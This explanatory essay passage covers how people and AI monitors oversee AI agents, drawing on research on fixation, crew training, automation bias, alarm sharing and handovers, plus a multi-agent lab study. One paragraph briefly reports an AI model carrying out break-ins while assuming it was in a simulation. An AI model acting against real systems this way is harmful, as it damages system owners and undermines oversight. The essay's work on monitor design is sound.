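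The simulator results don't show how often newcomers succeed. Newcomers made the corrections, but other newcomers may have accepted what the crew told them. A newcomer who knows little about the system could also talk a team out of a correct diagnosis. In the anaesthesia experiment, doctors who kept switching diagnoses did no better than those who fixated on one, so a newcomer probably helps more by asking for a test than by offering another theory.

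A fixated person may reject help. Van der Vlugt and Wieringa discuss this in a short paper, *Is Overcoming of Fixation Possible?* (in Johnson, ed., *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control*, 2002). They point out that fixated operators in an earlier study ignored advice and some alarms, and that training and alarm systems aim to prevent fixation, not to end it once it has begun. Drawing on the communication theorist Paul Watzlawick, they propose that the outsider first work out why the fixated person's behaviour makes sense to that person, because people can change what they are doing only once they realise what effect it has.

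Telling the engineer at the shop "You've got the wrong cause" would probably start an argument. Asking "What happened to the double charges after you disabled the button for ten seconds?" gives the engineer a chance to notice that nothing changed. This is still only a theory, as Van der Vlugt and Wieringa ran no experiment. They also acknowledge that Watzlawick's methods work over days or even years, while operators have minutes or hours.

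### Advisers and juniors who speak up

A plant can't rely on the right person happening to arrive when the crew needs help. After Three Mile Island, the US nuclear regulator required every plant to have a shift technical advisor, someone with a scientific or engineering education who helps the crew assess an emergency but doesn't operate the controls. Staying off the controls should leave the advisor more attention for diagnosis. However, the advisor may have worked the whole shift with the crew and absorbed its view of the plant. From 1985 the regulator also let plants give the job to a suitably qualified senior operator, who has other duties in an emergency. Every plant has the role because the regulator required it, so its wide use isn't evidence that it works, and there seems to be no controlled comparison of crews with and without an advisor.

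Sometimes one crew member understands a situation correctly but can't communicate it to the others. In December 1978, a United Airlines jet ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The NTSB concluded that the other two crew members had either not fully understood how serious the fuel shortage was or failed to communicate their concern to the captain. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior crew members to question their seniors' assessments and captains to listen.

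The evidence on whether this training works is mixed. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of it. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and changed their behaviour as intended, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether flying had become safer. Crashes are so rare that even a large effect would be hard to detect.

*Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues, 2016) reports a less encouraging result from a randomised experiment. The 71 practising anaesthetists attended a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated case in which they had reason to object to a colleague's actions. Those who had already attended the workshop didn't speak up significantly more than the others. Uncertainty about the problem was among the obstacles participants mentioned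 most often.

Giving junior engineers permission to pause an agent might help where encouraging them to speak up does not. They can pause it first and ask questions afterwards, without having to be certain or win an argument with a senior colleague.

### When a second person adds little

Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) tested whether two people catch more of a machine's errors than one. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, they compared two-person crews with students working alone on a simulated flight task, with automated aids that sometimes failed. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aids didn't report and to follow wrong directions that other instruments contradicted. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but it didn't help them notice the unreported events.

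Both members of a crew had from the start watched the same displays and received the same advice from their aids. Neither was a newcomer, so the finding about crews doesn't contradict the evidence for fresh observers.

Some arithmetic shows how much a shared view can matter. Suppose an engineer working alone misses 30 of 100 harmful actions, and so would a colleague. If one engineer's misses have nothing to do with the other's, the two together miss only 30% × 30% = 9%. But suppose that 20 of the 100 actions look harmless on the screen that both engineers use. Each misses those 20 plus 10 of the other 80, and together they miss

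*20 + 80 × (10/80)² ≈ 21*

The second engineer then catches 9 extra harmful actions instead of 21. A third engineer at the same screen would catch about one more. Giving the second engineer a different source of information, such as the bank's records, would help far more.

People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking, because neither feels fully responsible, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. If each engineer's miss rate rose from 30% to 60%, the pair would miss 36% even with no shared blind spots, more than the 30% missed by one careful engineer. The pair does worse than that engineer once each member's miss rate exceeds √0.30, or about 55%.

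Woods and colleagues list several ways for a team to get a fresh view without waiting for a newcomer. The team can add someone with a different background, have some members form their view separately, or ask one member to criticise the others' assessment. They say only that these methods may help in principle. Forming views separately is easy enough to try on any serious anomaly, since the second engineer only has to look at the orders before hearing the first one's opinion.

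A second checker can also seem effective without having caught anything. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Emergency Preparedness (or Pretending)* describes rehearsals in a nuclear plant's simulator in which colleagues and supervisors checked the operators' steps. When the operators made no mistakes, nobody learned whether the checkers would have caught one. A company that requires two people to approve every deletion could have the same problem. Planting some bad deletion requests in a test system would show what the second approval adds.

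### Ways to divide the work

A company with several overseers has to decide what each one watches and which actions each may take. Nobody seems to have compared the following arrangements for overseeing AI agents, so the second column contains predictions.

| Arrangement | Error it should reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One person for each group of agents | Diffusion of responsibility, because every agent has a named overseer | Problems that cross between groups may go unnoticed |
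| A separate diagnostician | Cognitive lockup, because someone keeps watching the other agents | A skilled person who often has little to do |
| A person who may only halt agents | Stepping in too late, or making the problem worse with a wrong fix | More needless stops |
| One central place for all alarms | Failure to connect related alarms | Overload when many alarms arrive at once |
| Alarms shared among several people | Overload | Software that knows who is free, and more people trained to respond |

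Grouping works best when agents that depend on each other stay together. The shop's email agent uses the refund agent's list, so one engineer should watch both. A group should also be no larger than the fan-out, the number of agents one person can manage.

A separate diagnostician investigates the unusual fault while a colleague monitors everything else, but it is hard to keep the diagnostician free for this. Woods and colleagues describe a busy weekend at a large hospital, where the anaesthetist in charge was also the backup for emergencies. Under pressure from surgeons and a nurse to start the waiting operations, she committed every available anaesthetist, including herself. The operations went well and no trauma patient arrived. But for a time nobody was free to start a major trauma case, although patients who needed immediate surgery came in once or twice a week. An engineer held in reserve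 for anomalies will likewise look available for routine work whenever the team falls behind.

Someone who is only allowed to halt an agent doesn't need to know why it is misbehaving and can't apply the wrong fix. The shop could give this authority to its customer-service manager, who may hear about wrong refunds before any engineer does. However, the manager can't investigate and will stop some agents needlessly. The manager also needs to know which tasks are dangerous to interrupt halfway.

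In the same proceedings edited by Johnson, Gulbrandsøy and Reistad theoretically compared central and distributed alarm handling. In the central version, one or two control-room operators deal with every alarm. In the distributed version, software sends each alarm to whoever is most available, including people out in the plant with handheld devices. They used a fault tree, a diagram that combines the probabilities of separate failures, to estimate that the distributed version would make alarm handling 5% to 50% more reliable. The gain depends on workload and on how many people can handle the same alarm. There is no gain with fewer than two such people, and with a large number the system handles fewer alarms.

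These estimates rest on assumed error rates, so they are much weaker evidence than an experiment. Gulbrandsøy and Reistad also acknowledge that fault trees represent common errors poorly, and these presumably include blind spots that several operators share.

They also suggest assigning whole problems instead of single alarms, so that one person gets every later alarm with the same cause. This would keep two engineers from applying conflicting fixes to the same agent, but it would also send all the new evidence to the person most likely to explain it away. A colleague who also receives the alarms, but leaves the fixing to the first engineer, could catch some of what the first engineer dismisses.

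### AI systems as second observers

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some developers already get second opinions from AI by having models judge finished code. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement between agents, like agreement between engineers, is weaker evidence when both are likely to make the same mistake, and two agents that read the same ambiguous instruction may well misread it in the same way.

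*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on who catches whose errors. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that used an X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how tiny crystals pack together in a film. A lead agent passed the scientist's goals to specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live charts. The three experiments took more than 50 hours of active work. Afterwards, an AI system read all the messages and identified who had introduced each corrected error and who had caught it.

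| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist agents' errors that the scientist caught | 3 of 24 (12%) | 8 of 64 (12%) | 15 of 57 (26%) |
| Lead agent's errors that the scientist caught | 12 of 53 (23%) | 4 of 73 (5%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |
| All agents' errors that the scientist caught | 15 of 77 (19%) | 12 of 137 (9%) | 26 of 121 (21%) |
| All agents' errors that a different agent caught | 29 of 77 (38%) | 85 of 137 (62%) | 41 of 121 (34%) |
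| All agents' errors that the same agent caught | 33 of 77 (43%) | 40 of 137 (29%) | 54 of 121 (45%) |

*(The last three rows add up the published counts for the lead agent and the specialists.)*

These percentages cover only errors that somebody caught. They aren't detection rates, because nobody knows how many errors everyone missed. When an agent corrected itself within a minute, the scientist had nothing to catch, so a low share doesn't mean that the scientist was inattentive.

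In the second experiment, the specialists caught 43 of the lead agent's 73 errors. The lead made many wrong statements about the specialists' own programs. It had a smaller working memory than in the other experiments, and the software condensed its history 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others.

The scientist and the agents tended to catch different kinds of error. The scientist often noticed that a result looked physically wrong, usually on a chart. In this way the scientist caught measurements drifting towards the wrong one of two crystal structures, and an agent reporting orientations where the data contained no valid peak. The agents often found problems by reading code, logs and files. They also caught the scientist's slips, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten.

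In one case, the scientist wanted measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent confirmed the setting, but the scientist saw on a chart that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. The setting showed only what someone had requested, as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. The scientist made only one of the fixes recorded across the three experiments, so a person can be a useful second observer even if they can't repair anything.

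The study involved one expert scientist at one instrument. It had no comparison group in which agents worked without the scientist or without checking each other. The sorting also depended on an AI model's judgement. A person who rechecked samples of the traced corrections and decisions confirmed between 62% and 86% of them. The broad pattern of who caught what is probably more reliable than any one percentage.

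An AI system can also act as a newcomer. When Anthropic investigated the break-ins, it showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. The model could evidently interpret the evidence, but did so differently after hours of assuming that everything was simulated.

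An AI monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistaken premise. A company could therefore use two monitors, one that reads the reasoning and one that gets only the user's instructions, the agent's actions and their results. With less context, the second monitor would probably raise more false alarms. It might flag a deletion that the user had approved an hour earlier, for example. Because of these false alarms, it is better suited to checking a few irreversible actions than every file edit.

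### Handovers

When one overseer replaces another, the incoming person can act as a fresh observer. After the explosion on Apollo 13 in 1970, flight director Glynn Lunney had been on shift for ten minutes when controllers proposed shutting off a second fuel cell, which would have permanently cut the main spacecraft's power supply by two-thirds in total. In an account that Woods and colleagues reproduce, Lunney asked whether the oxygen pressure was still falling, whether it might be levelling off, and whether the controller was sure. The controller checked once more with his support team, who all agreed, and Lunney gave the order.

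Lunney later called this "stalling". The questions took little time and changed nothing, because the controllers were right. If the controllers had been wrong, the questions would have been the last chance to find out before the valve was closed.

A handover can also remove the newcomer's advantage. Suppose the engineer at the shop goes home and leaves the note "Double charges caused by double-clicking, fix in progress." The next engineer starts with the wrong explanation and none of the first engineer's doubts about it, and may spend the evening adjusting the button.

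Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced a standard structure for handovers between trainee doctors at nine hospitals. The outgoing doctor described how ill the patient was, summarised the case, listed what remained to be done and explained what might go wrong. The incoming doctor then repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23%, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The study also doesn't show whether incoming doctors corrected more wrong diagnoses.

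For the shop, a similar handover might look like this.

| What to pass on | Example |
|---|---|
| What is running and what has stopped | The refund agent is paused. The invoice agent is running |
| What has happened, according to independent records | The payment company shows 24 refunds |
| The next deadline | The auditor's report goes out at 14:00 |
| Evidence that doesn't fit | Double charges continued after I disabled the button |
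| What nobody has checked | Whether the affected customers have subscriptions |
| The current explanation, and how sure I am | Double-clicking, about 60% |

The explanation comes last so that the incoming engineer can form a view before reading it. This takes a few minutes longer, which is acceptable if the risky agents are paused. The row on unchecked facts may be the most valuable because, in this case, it points directly to the real cause.

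A handover from an AI monitor to a person needs more detail, because the person has usually not been following the run. The alert should include the exact action, whether the monitor has blocked or only flagged it, how much time is left, and what the monitor couldn't check. With an alert such as "Agent asked to delete 4,000 orders. Paused, nothing deleted. No comparison with payment records", the engineer knows where to look. If the alert instead gives a diagnosis, such as "Routine removal of duplicates, low risk", an engineer with 20 other alerts will probably accept it.

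An explanation can also sound more certain each time it is passed on. The agent writes that the orders "may be duplicates", the monitor's alert calls them "likely duplicates", and the engineer's note for the next shift mentions "the duplicates". The monitor and the first engineer only repeated the agent's guess, but the next engineer appears to have three sources that agree. No experiment seems to have measured how often this happens with AI agents. A simple precaution is to record where each explanation came from and whether anyone has tested it.
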